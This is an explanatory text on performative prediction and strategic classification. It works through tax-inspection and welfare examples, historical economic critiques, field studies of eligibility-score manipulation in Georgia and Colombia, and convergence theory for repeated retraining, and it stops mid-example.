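# Feedback loops between an AI authority and the people it governs

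## An algorithmic authority, its population and the loop between them

An algorithmic authority is an institution, or an AI system acting for one, that makes decisions about people by a rule and revises the rule using data about the same people. Examples include banks that score loan applicants and tax offices that use predictions to decide which returns to inspect. People respond to such rules, as when a borrower closes a credit line because it lowers their score or a taxpayer drops a doubtful deduction. When the authority next fits its rule to fresh data, the data already reflect people's responses to the old rule, and the new rule leads to further responses. Economists have worried about this loop since the 1920s, and a branch of machine learning has been devoted to it since 2020.

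Most of what researchers know about these feedback loops concerns narrow scoring systems, which attach one prediction and one decision to each person. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a bank's loan decisions, a school district's graduation forecasts and a car navigation system as its guiding examples. How far the findings apply to an AI with general powers of government is an open question.

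### One turn of the loop

Take a tax office that has to decide how many returns to inspect. It predicts what share of this year's returns will be false, calls that share θ (theta), and inspects the same share, picking returns at random. Inspection deters, so a larger θ means fewer cheats. Suppose 60% of people would cheat if the office inspected nobody, and every 10 percentage points of inspection remove 5 points of cheating. The false share is then 0.6 − 0.5θ. Suppose also that the office learns the true false share at the end of each year, a luxury that no real tax office enjoys. Each year then runs through four steps:

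1. The office announces an inspection rate, or simply applies one.
2. Taxpayers form a belief about the rate, from the announcement or from neighbours who have had an inspection.
3. They decide whether to cheat.
4. The office counts the false returns and makes that share its prediction, and therefore its inspection rate, for the next year.

If the office inspects 20% of returns in the first year, half of all returns turn out false, so it inspects 50% the next year. Cheating then drops to 35%, the office lowers its inspection rate to match, and cheating rises to 42.5%. Both rates move toward 40%, and their distance from it halves each year.

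Much of the theory leaves out the second step. Models of strategic classification, which study people who adjust their data to get a better result from a classifier, usually assume that everyone knows the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead studies the case where the authority keeps its rule secret and people have to estimate it from whatever data they can see. The theory of performative prediction (prediction that changes the outcomes or behaviour it predicts) combines belief and behaviour in a "distribution map", a function from a deployed rule to the data the population produces under it. In the tax example, the map is the formula 0.6 − 0.5θ.

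*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the map in the basic theory has no memory, so deploying the same rule always leads to the same data, whatever came before. This assumption does not fit taxpayers who still remember a harsh year, though some later models do give the population a memory.

### Terms from game theory and machine learning

A decision rule maps what the authority observes about a person to what that person receives or must do. The tax office's rule is simple, since every return faces the same chance of inspection. A more realistic rule would depend on the return itself, for example on the size of the deductions. This would allow gaming, which means changing what the authority observes without changing the quality it is trying to measure. A taxpayer who splits one large false deduction into several small ones is gaming, while one who starts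 filing honestly has made an improvement, a change in the quality itself. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives each person an observable score, such as an exam mark, and a separate hidden state, qualified or unqualified, so a score can rise without a change in qualification. Random inspection leaves nothing on the return to game, so the running example is a favorable case for the office, in which the whole response is improvement.

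Loss measures how wrong a rule's predictions are, and training a rule means making its loss small. Here the loss is the average of (y − θ)² over all returns, where y is 1 for a false return and 0 for an honest one. This average is smallest when θ equals the share of false returns, which is why the office copies that share in step 4.

A best response is the action that serves a party best, given what the other party is doing. A cheat gains g when no inspector comes and pays a fine f when one does. If the probability of inspection is θ, cheating is the best response when (1 − θ)g is larger than θf, or equivalently when θ is below g/(g + f). People differ in what they could gain and in how much a fine would hurt them, so the share who cheat falls gradually as inspection becomes more likely.

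In a Nash equilibrium, each party's action is a best response to the other's, as when the office inspects 40% and 40% cheat. The counterpart in machine learning is a stable rule, which would stay the same if it were retrained on data collected under it.

A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits first, and a follower, who responds. An office that knew the formula 0.6 − 0.5θ could lead by counting the taxpayers' response as part of its own loss, and it would set θ at 42.5%. Slightly fewer people would then cheat and the returns would be slightly easier to predict, but the average loss would fall only from 0.24 to about 0.239. Only 38.75% of returns would be false under this rule, so an office that retrained on the year's data would abandon it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) state the general correspondence in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*: stable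 rules match Nash equilibria, while optimal rules, those with the lowest loss once the response counts, match Stackelberg equilibria. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) observes that which of the two is relevant depends on who reveals what first. A tax office that publishes a binding rate before the filing season is a leader.

### From economic forecasts to performative prediction

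Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work with the tools of theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who recount this history, contrast his argument with a result from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Simon's argument uses a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The tax office's 40% is one such point.

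Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated with colleagues how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked steady, and the Bank used it to argue that interest rates could keep money growth in check without direct limits on lending. A reform in 1971 removed the limits, and within a couple of years the broad measure of money had grown faster than the formula predicted. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that similar formulas broke down in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the formula for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart's law, which he stated in a "jocular footnote" in 1975, is that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern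 later supplied the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British episode is not a clean test of the law, because Goodhart blamed much of the breakdown on banks competing for deposits after the reform, while critics blamed loose monetary policy.

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gave the argument a general form, which economists now call the Lucas critique. An economic model summarises how people make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect of policy. A change of policy therefore changes the model, so past data cannot show what a new policy will do unless the economist also works out how people will revise their decisions. The error can be large. Lucas calculated that the effect of an investment tax credit could differ by a factor of about seven, depending on whether firms expected the credit to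 be permanent or temporary.

Lucas also noticed that forecasters kept refitting their equations to recent data. He granted that this helped them predict the near future, but it did not help them judge a policy that nobody had tried. Retraining a model has the same weakness. Last year's tax returns are evidence about behaviour at last year's inspection rate, and an office that wants to know what would happen at twice that rate needs either a theory of how taxpayers behave or an experiment. Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence", because people react predictably only to rules they understand.

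In computer science, *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people respond to a rule used to judge them. It starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents would soon buy books just to raise it. In the paper's model, "Jury" publishes a classifier and "Contestant" can then alter the input at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected alters the input whenever doing so gains acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury chooses the classifier with that response in mind. Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy, the usual defence against gaming, was weak because rules leak and outsiders can often reconstruct them from past decisions.

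Performative prediction followed in 2020. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets aside why people respond and considers only how much the data change when the rule changes. This covers gaming, but also cases where nobody manipulates anything. For example, drivers who all take the route that a navigation system recommends will congest it. Because of such cases, Kehrenberg and colleagues resist treating the field as Goodhart's law under a new name. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. A bank that expects a default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. In the tax example, as with the drivers, the prediction makes itself less accurate: a forecast of widespread cheating brings inspectors, who reduce the cheating.

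The experiments in both founding papers used real records, but the researchers assumed how people would respond to a rule instead of observing it. Hardt and colleagues took review spam from a Brazilian social network and modelled what it would cost spammers to change their messages. Perdomo and colleagues took a credit-scoring data set and used a formula to change the applicants' features.

### What "unstable" can mean

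People who call such a loop unstable may have any of four complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

There may be no equilibrium. Suppose every taxpayer faces a fine equal to the gain from cheating, so that everybody cheats when the office inspects less than half the returns and nobody cheats otherwise. An office that inspects every return finds no false ones and stops inspecting. The next year every return is false, and it inspects them all again. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with the same structure. Simon's argument fails here because the response jumps from full inspection to none at one half, so it never meets the diagonal, where the inspection rate would reproduce itself. The office could commit to inspecting half the returns, and nobody would cheat, but it would then have no reason in its records to inspect anyone. The example depends on what taxpayers do at exactly one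 half, where they are indifferent. If half of them cheated, there would be an equilibrium.

An equilibrium may also be unstable, so that small departures from it grow. Suppose the share of returns that are false is 1.1 − 1.2θ, limited to between 0 and 1, where θ is the share inspected. If the office inspects 50%, it finds 50% false and stays there. But an office that starts at 45% finds 56% false and raises inspections to 56%. It then finds 42.8% false, and the swings widen each year until it alternates between inspecting everyone and inspecting no one. The office overshoots because it moves all the way to each year's figure, while each additional percentage point of inspection reduces false returns by 1.2 points. If it moved only halfway towards each year's figure, it would settle at 50% within a few years.

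Even when a stable rule exists, an authority may be unable to find it. An office can search by trial and error when it has a single number to set, but a rule with hundreds of weights is harder to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once people respond strongly enough, computing even an approximately stable rule is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which no efficient general method is known. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response linear. They also proved that any method that works by retraining and observing the result can need exponentially many rounds. These are worst-case results, and a stable rule may be much easier to find for a particular population.

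Finally, the loop may settle on a bad outcome. In the first version of the tax example, it settles where 40% of people cheat every year and honest taxpayers are inspected as often as cheats. That outcome is mathematically stable but unfair to honest taxpayers. Retraining will not reveal the problem, because a stable rule is by definition the best fit to the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers for this reason, and note that a different rule may have a lower loss. But loss measures only the authority's errors. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes lenders whose later data include only the loans they approved, and feedback that can shrink a group's share of the training data until the group disappears from it. Its starkest case is a hospital model that predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving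 treatment because of the prediction, the patient may die as a result, and the death is then recorded as a correct prediction.

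## How people respond to a rule that scores them

The tax example used one formula, 0.6 − 0.5θ, to represent everything taxpayers do. Whether such a loop settles depends on how steeply people respond, which depends on what they gain from a better result, what it takes to get one, and what they think the rule is.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Most models of the response share a simple core. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a review of the field, writes it as the value of the result minus the cost of changing one's data. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, let the cost grow with the square of the change, so that a small change is almost free and each further step costs more than the last. Someone whose natural behaviour is x₀ then chooses x to maximise

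βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

where β is the weight that the rule gives to the behaviour and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. One more unit of change brings in β and costs c(x − x₀), so the person stops where the two are equal, at x = x₀ + β/c. Behaviour shifts by the weight divided by the cost.

Suppose a welfare office cuts a household's monthly grant by $6 for every sheep the household reports. Suppose also that the trouble of hiding n sheep is equivalent to losing cn²/2 dollars a month, where c is 2. The household hides 6/2 = 3 sheep, which adds $18 to the grant for $9 worth of trouble. Hiding a fourth would add $6 to the grant but $7 worth of trouble. If the office doubles the deduction to $12, the household hides twice as many sheep, and the trouble quadruples to $36. Now suppose the office also deducts $6 for every room in the house, and c for rooms is 60. The same formula gives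 6/60, or a tenth of a room, so in practice nobody hides any rooms.

In the theory of performative prediction, the sensitivity, ε, is the size of the shift for a given change in the rule. For the sheep, ε is 1/c, or half a sheep for every extra dollar of deduction.

Hidden sheep are hardest to correct for when some households can hide more than others. If every household hid exactly three, the office could add three to each report and recover the true counts. But suppose one family has relatives in the next valley and can hide animals at a third of the usual cost. It hides nine of its ten sheep and reports one, while a neighbour with five sheep and no such relatives reports two. The richer family now looks poorer, and no uniform correction can restore the order. Björkegren and colleagues include this difference in their model as "gaming ability". In one simulation, where some people could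 change their behaviour at a tenth of the cost that others faced, a standard regression had a squared error of 0.27 on untouched data and almost 4,000 once people responded to it. They chose the numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail. They also point out that the difference can help the authority. If the people it wants to select are the ones who find the change easiest, it can use the change to help identify them.

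### Cut-offs and the people who miss them

Many decisions are all or nothing. Suppose the office instead pays $20 a month to any household with five sheep or fewer, and hiding sheep costs the same as before. Hiding four sheep costs $16, which is less than the payment, but hiding five costs $25. Households with six to nine sheep therefore all report exactly five, and households with ten or more tell the truth. A chart of the reports would show a spike at five and nothing from six to nine.

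Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, showed that this pattern is general. When people know the rule perfectly and maximise their own gain, any response to a cut-off produces a jump in the number of people at the cut-off and an empty stretch on the losing side. If moving is harder for some people than for others, that changes who moves, but those who do still move to the cut-off.

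Real scores often lack the jump at the cut-off that the standard model predicts. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which run smoothly through 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates (though lenders look at other things too). The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy a few fake reviews, yet restaurants do not pile up at the rounding points. High school exit exams in New York did have a jump at the pass mark, but only because the teachers who graded them raised the scores of pupils who had narrowly failed. The jump vanished after a grading reform in 2012. The teachers could behave as the standard model predicts because they knew the pass mark and, unlike their pupils, controlled the score directly.

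Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a "noisy response" instead. Each person aims for the cut-off with some random error, so some fall short and others do more than they need to, which blurs both the spike and the gap. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who could see the exact formula still varied widely in how they responded, so the noise need not come from secrecy.

Noise also limits how much the data can change when the authority moves the cut-off. If σ is the typical size of the error, moving the cut-off by some amount can change the distribution of the data by at most that amount divided by 2σ. For a single cut-off, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable rule exists when some people respond perfectly and the rest, however few, never respond. With noisy responses, there is always at least one rule that retraining in small steps would leave unchanged. An authority that wrongly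 assumes perfect responses also tends to be too harsh. Across a broad class of plausible models, that assumption leads to the highest cut-off, and qualified people must make extra effort to meet it.

People's mistakes about a rule can lean in one direction, in which case they don't cancel out across a large population as random errors do. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) gave 100 Americans a bar chart of the true weights that an AI system placed on parts of a college application. Participants had to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1, so participants had all the information they needed to find the best division.

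With two items of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found a best answer. With two items of unequal weight, only 5 of 24 did, and with four unequal items, only 1 of 24. Most of those who missed it spread their time too evenly. In the four-item version, the best plan gave eight hours to the interview, about four more than participants gave it on average. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted. The task was hypothetical and the groups were small, but the errors are too lopsided to be random noise, since people gave too little time to the item with the most weight and too much to the one with the least.

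Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse when people misread its rule than when they game it expertly. This happens when the errors leave more qualified applicants than unqualified ones below the cut-off.

### Copying what worked for others

People who cannot work out a rule may copy someone who has passed. Podimata finds no agreed model of how people act on partial knowledge of a rule. Researchers have studied copying less than calculation. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* mentions one exception, a 2024 model by Xie and colleagues in which unqualified people imitate qualified ones.

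When people copy one another, their response to a rule can start slowly and then speed up. In the sheep example, suppose that each year every household talks to one other household chosen at random, and an honest household that meets one that hides sheep starts hiding sheep half the time. If s is the share of households that hide sheep, it grows by ½s(1 − s) a year. When 1% hide sheep, the share rises by about half a percentage point a year. When half do, it rises by 12.5 points a year, and growth slows again as fewer honest households remain. An office that examined its data in the early years would find almost no hiding and might conclude that its rule was safe.

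A distribution map without memory cannot describe this gradual spread. A model in which each person responds alone also leaves out people who act together. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of Uber drivers who coordinate when they log on and off to push up fares.

### When people cheat and when they improve

Whether people respond to a rule by gaming it or by improving depends partly on what the rule measures. Podimata separates features that cause the outcome from features that merely accompany it. For example, studying more makes someone a better student, but changing schools to get a higher class rank does not. If a rule gives weight only to causes, people who chase a better score also improve.

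Often, though, cheating and studying can both raise the same score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* models this case, with cheating easier but studying more effective. Neither raises the score by a fixed amount, so each person has to weigh the effort against the chance of passing.

Suppose a person gains 1 by passing an exam, loses 0.1 by cheating and loses 0.2 by studying. Cheating adds between 0 and 20 marks and studying adds between 5 and 25, with every value in each range equally likely. Someone who is one mark short is certain to pass by studying, for a net gain of 0.8. Cheating gives them a 95% chance of passing and an expected net gain of 0.85, so cheating is better. At four marks short, studying still guarantees a pass, but cheating works only 80% of the time and its expected net gain drops to 0.7. The two options are equal at two marks short. People closer than that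 cheat, people between 2 and 21 marks short study, and anyone further away does neither.

If studying takes 0.4 units of effort instead, nobody studies. Everyone up to 18 marks below the pass mark cheats, and the rest give up. The paper also reports an intermediate pattern, in which people just below the pass mark cheat, those somewhat lower study, and those even lower cheat because studying takes too much effort for such an uncertain result.

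In all three patterns, the people just below the pass mark take the easy gamble and cheat. Raising the mark doesn't end the cheating, because the people just below the new mark cheat instead. Which pattern appears depends only on how difficult and how effective cheating and improving are. An authority that wants less cheating therefore has to make cheating harder or improving easier. These are results about a model, and the paper's numerical tests use simulated responses to credit-score statistics. Its only real-world support is a remark that students who cheat tend to have higher grades, which could have many other explanations.

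### Responding to a rule that nobody has seen

In the models above, people know the rule or have an estimate of it. Job applicants often know only that a computer will assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested the effect of this knowledge alone in twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expect a human assessor, which they call the AI assessment effect.

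In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. A random half learned that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. Neither group learned what the task was. The AI group rated their approach as more analytical than the other group did (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

In a later study with a real consequence, researchers offered 1,789 online workers a place in a research pool if they did well on a task that involved ranking eight attributes by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking put the analytical attributes higher. The effect also appeared among 278 freelancers who applied for a real event-planning job, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment in that group, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

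People seem to do this because they believe an AI will put more emphasis on analytical qualities than a person would. Participants in the college study expected a large difference (5.79 for an AI against 4.19 for a person). To test whether this belief drove the behaviour, Goergen and colleagues tried to change the belief. They asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and these participants ranked themselves much as others did for a human judge. In another study, they told participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition. The effect then reversed, and people presented themselves as slightly less analytical for an AI than for a human. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between belief and behaviour, because the researchers changed the belief themselves.

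In one study, participants described their approach to tasks in two surveys at least four days apart, and for many of them the assessor changed between surveys, from human to AI or the reverse. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6 out of 7 for how analytical their approach was, 27% of participants would have been selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

The figure depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose as an example, although they report similar patterns at other cut-offs. The average score under AI assessment was about 6, so many people were close enough to the cut-off for a small shift to move them across it. Some would probably have crossed it anyway, since few people answer a questionnaire identically twice. The first survey still gives some idea of how far people moved from their ordinary descriptions of themselves. People who described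 themselves with no assessment in view averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those assessed by a human and 5.85 for those assessed by an AI.

People who believe an AI is assessing them may change their behaviour even when no AI is involved. Before their experiments, Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had just taken a company's game-based hiring test. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour. But the company's software did not use AI, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works. The correlation was weak (0.12) and relied on applicants' own reports.

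People respond to what they believe the rule is. An authority can therefore change the data it collects without changing the rule, just by announcing that an AI now applies it. An employer that retrained a hiring model on answers given after such an announcement would be fitting it partly to applicants' guesses about AI. The experiments also suggest that information can correct these guesses, at least for a few minutes. None of the studies followed people through repeated applications, where they might learn what the assessor actually rewards.

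### Who games a public programme

Governments that cannot observe incomes often estimate them from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as livestock or the materials of a house. Economists call this a proxy means test. The test scores a household on its possessions, and the score affects how much money the household receives, so people have a strong reason to change what the interviewer finds.

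The simplest response is to misreport. In Indonesia, researchers added a single question about flat-screen televisions to a census. Björkegren and colleagues report that this led households to under-report their ownership of such televisions by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look less wealthy.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, used the records of every interview for Georgia's welfare programme from April 2015 to June 2019. A household's monthly payment falls in steps as its score rises, and the largest step comes at 65,000 points. Households' initial scores were spread smoothly around that point, but after reassessments, their final scores were bunched just below it.

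The records also show who started each reassessment. The agency reassesses a household after an event such as a birth, and a household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new interview after a year. About 10% of households just below 65,000 points asked for one, compared with about 30% just above. Reassessments started by the agency showed no such jump, which suggests that the households caused the bunching.

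McConnell and Millán-Quijano explain the decision with a variant of the cost-benefit model. Let p be the chance that a new interview lowers the score and q the chance that the agency catches the household giving false information. A household asks for the interview when

p(1 − q)G − qL > C

where G is the gain from a higher payment, L the loss from a sanction (suspension for at least a year) and C the time and trouble of the interview. They found that p and q were about the same on both sides of 65,000, so the larger gain just above the line is the likely reason for the extra requests. The payment also drops at 57,000 points, by a third as much, and there they found no bunching and no extra requests. The smaller gain was apparently not worth the trouble.

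In the interviews they had requested, households were much less likely than before to be recorded as having livestock. Land and the quality of the house did not change. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which people change what is easy to change, although the data cannot show whether families hid their animals or sold them. A family that sells a cow has not lied, but it has not become poorer in the way the score suggests.

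The families in the main sample had an average income of about $100 a month, and those who asked for a new interview because of the cut-off were poorer than the average. Some requests must have been honest attempts to correct a wrong score. Even so, McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost to the state at 25% of its initial spending on the families they studied, which they consider a conservative estimate.

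In Colombia, local officials did much of the manipulation of poverty scores. From 1994 the government used a "Census of the Poor" to give each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipalities ran the interviews and entered the answers into software that the central government supplied. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities.

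At first the scores formed a smooth curve. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 the number of families dropped sharply just above 47 points, and the drop grew each year until 2003. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, and found smooth curves. The recession of 1999 or a quirk of the formula is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

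Several details suggest that officials manipulated the scores. In most places the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so whoever lowered the score had done it by changing the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of them below the cut-off. Someone had found a combination of answers that produced a low enough score and reused it. Households played a part too, and there were stories of families hiding their assets or borrowing other people's children for the interview. But scattered lies by households would shift the whole curve of scores to the left, rather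 than cause a sudden drop at exactly 47 points just after officials received the formula.

The officials seem to have wanted votes. In the early years many people thought that an interview alone would qualify them, and the number of interviews rose before local elections. Once people understood that they needed a low score, a low score became a bigger favour than an interview. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 points was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close. Camacho and Conover found no such link in other months. The drop was somewhat smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, though that evidence is weaker.

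By one rough calculation, about three million people had their scores lowered between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. The benefits they could claim came to about 7% of the health and social security budget. Not all of that was necessarily waste, since some of them may have been truly in need.

In 2003 the government began a second census, with a new questionnaire, a secret formula and limits on interviews before elections in some municipalities. Individuals still manipulated the second census, according to a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that Camacho and Conover cite.

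In the standard model, the authority is separate from the people it scores, but Colombia's mayors were part of the authority. They knew the formula, controlled the data and gained from low scores, much like the teachers in New York. This made their response fast and precise enough to produce the sharp edge that ordinary credit scores lack.

The Colombian government gave officials the formula, but fish vendors in Chile had to infer the inspectors' rule from enforcement. Chile bans the sale of an endangered fish, and vendors stood to gain from knowing how inspectors chose where and when to check. According to a 2019 study by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, summarised by Björkegren and colleagues, stepping up enforcement can help vendors work out the rule and get around it more effectively. Like the Georgian households, the vendors did the gaming themselves, but they became better at it as the authorities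 enforced the ban. A tax office that raises its inspection rate may likewise teach taxpayers how it chooses whom to inspect, so they could respond differently to the same rate a year later.

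## When repeated retraining settles on a stable rule

In the theory of performative prediction, the distribution map depends only on the current rule, so the theory leaves out slow copying and gradual learning. With that simplification, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule if a certain condition holds.

### From one rule to the next

In their framework a rule is a list of numbers, θ. A credit score may have dozens of them, one weight for each item on the application, while the tax office has only its inspection rate. Each person's record, z, holds their observed features and the outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of the rule on that record. The distribution map D(θ) gives the records that the population produces under θ. The "performative risk" of a rule is its average loss on the records that it brings about:

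PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

The rule enters this formula twice, through the loss and through the data. An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk with both effects counted. Retraining takes account of only the first. The authority collects records under its current rule θₜ, treats them as fixed, and adopts whichever rule would have had the lowest average loss on them:

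θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation, and stable rules are the ones it leaves unchanged.

A tax office has less honest taxpayers than before. All of them cheat if it inspects nobody, and each 10 percentage points of inspection still reduces cheating by 5 points, so the share of false returns is 1 − 0.5θ at inspection rate θ. Each year the office sets its inspection rate to the previous year's false share. If it starts with no inspections, every return is false, so it inspects them all the next year. Half the returns are then false, so it inspects half the year after. The rate then goes to 0.75 and 0.625 and approaches 2/3, alternating above and below it and halving the distance each year.

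The office uses its optimal rule in the fifth year, before it settles on the stable one. If a share p of returns is false, the average squared loss is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ². Substituting 1 − 0.5θ for p gives a performative risk of 1 − 2.5θ + 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.625, where the loss is 0.2188. But 68.75% of returns are false that year, and a prediction of 0.6875 would have reduced the loss on that year's returns to 0.2148, so the office switches to it. The extra inspections then deter some cheats and the false share drops to 65.6%, so refitting to the latest data raises the loss to 0.2266.

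### Why retraining converges when people respond weakly

The convergence theorem depends on three numbers. The first is the sensitivity, ε. If the authority changes its rule by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the records must shift to turn the old data into the new. In the tax example, raising θ by 0.1 turns 5% of returns from false to honest, so ε is 0.5.

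The second number, γ (gamma), measures how curved the loss is. Plotted against the rule, the loss forms a bowl, and the authority picks the rule at the bottom. When the rule moves by one unit, the slope of the bowl changes by at least γ. The squared loss (y − θ)² has slope 2(θ − y), so γ is 2. The third number, β (beta), is the most the slope can change when a record moves by one unit. For the squared loss, β is also 2.

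The theorem combines them into one ratio:

ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to it is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. In the tax example ρ is 0.5, which matches the halving.

The proof compares two rules at a distance d from each other. The data they produce differ by at most εd. That difference tilts the bowl, so the second bowl has a slope of at most βεd at the point where the first has its bottom. Each unit of movement toward the second bowl's bottom changes the slope by at least γ, so that bottom is at most βεd/γ, or ρd, away. Two rules that started d apart are therefore at most ρd apart after retraining. A stronger response from the population makes ρ larger, and a more sharply curved bowl makes it smaller. When ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two different rules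 closer together. Two different stable rules therefore can't both exist, because retraining leaves a stable rule where it was.

The argument requires the loss to be curved like a bowl. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, and retraining jumps between the two most extreme rules no matter how weakly people respond.

An authority can stabilise retraining by adding curvature to its loss. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining with a penalty on large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. In the earlier tax office example, inspections swung ever more widely because the false share was 1.1 − 1.2θ, which makes ρ 1.2. If the office adds 0.5θ² to its loss, γ rises from 2 to 3, ρ falls to 0.8, and the swings die out. However, the prediction becomes biased, since the office settles at about 41% inspection while 61% of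 returns are false. Hardt shows how to recover the stable rule of the original problem, which is 50% here, from the biased rule if the authority knows how strongly people respond.

The speed of convergence also matters, because each round may take a year. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining reaches the stable rule only in the limit, so in practice the authority stops once the updates are small enough. If the tax office starts 2/3 away from its stable rule and ρ is 0.5, it is within one percentage point of that rule after seven rounds. With ρ at 0.95, it could take up to 82 rounds under the same bound.

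Hardt offers a shortcut for populations whose response to the rule is linear. The tax office's first three rates were 0, 1 and 0.5. The second change was −0.5 times the first, so the slope of the response must be −0.5, and the office can solve θ = 1 − 0.5θ and move directly to the stable rate of 2/3. The shortcut fails if taxpayers also change for other reasons in the meantime, because the office cannot separate those changes from their response to the rule.

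For more general problems, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that does not slow down as ρ approaches 1 and still works when ρ equals 1. The method finds a small set of rules for the authority to choose among at random, and averaging their weights gives a single, approximately stable rule. The number of rules the authority must try grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The paper counts trials because new deployments can be much more limited than data. Its example is a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

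All of this assumes the authority has enough records to know exactly what each rule does. With a limited sample, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee only that retraining ends up close to the stable rule, and only if ρ is below one half. The number of records they needed also grows exponentially with the number of items in each record. Later work largely relaxed these requirements for authorities that adjust their rule a little at a time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2020 result by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues in which the authority changes its rule slightly after every record and still converges if ρ is below 1 and its steps shrink at the right pace.

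### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal rules with a coin. Each coin carries a mark, x, which is either +1 or −1, and its chance of landing heads is

½ + μx + εθx

The forecaster predicts ½ + θx, where x is the coin's mark. The bias the coin would have without any forecast is μ, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a coin marked +1 lands heads 70% of the time if the forecaster ignores the mark (θ = 0). Heads comes up more often as the forecaster predicts it more confidently.

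The forecaster replaces the weight θ with μ + εθ at each retraining. Starting from zero, the weight rises to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and it tends to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. Unlike the tax office, the forecaster doesn't overshoot, because this forecast reinforces itself. At the stable rule, the forecaster gives a coin marked +1 a 76.7% chance of heads, and 76.7% of such coins land heads.

The expected squared loss of any weight is

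¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ²

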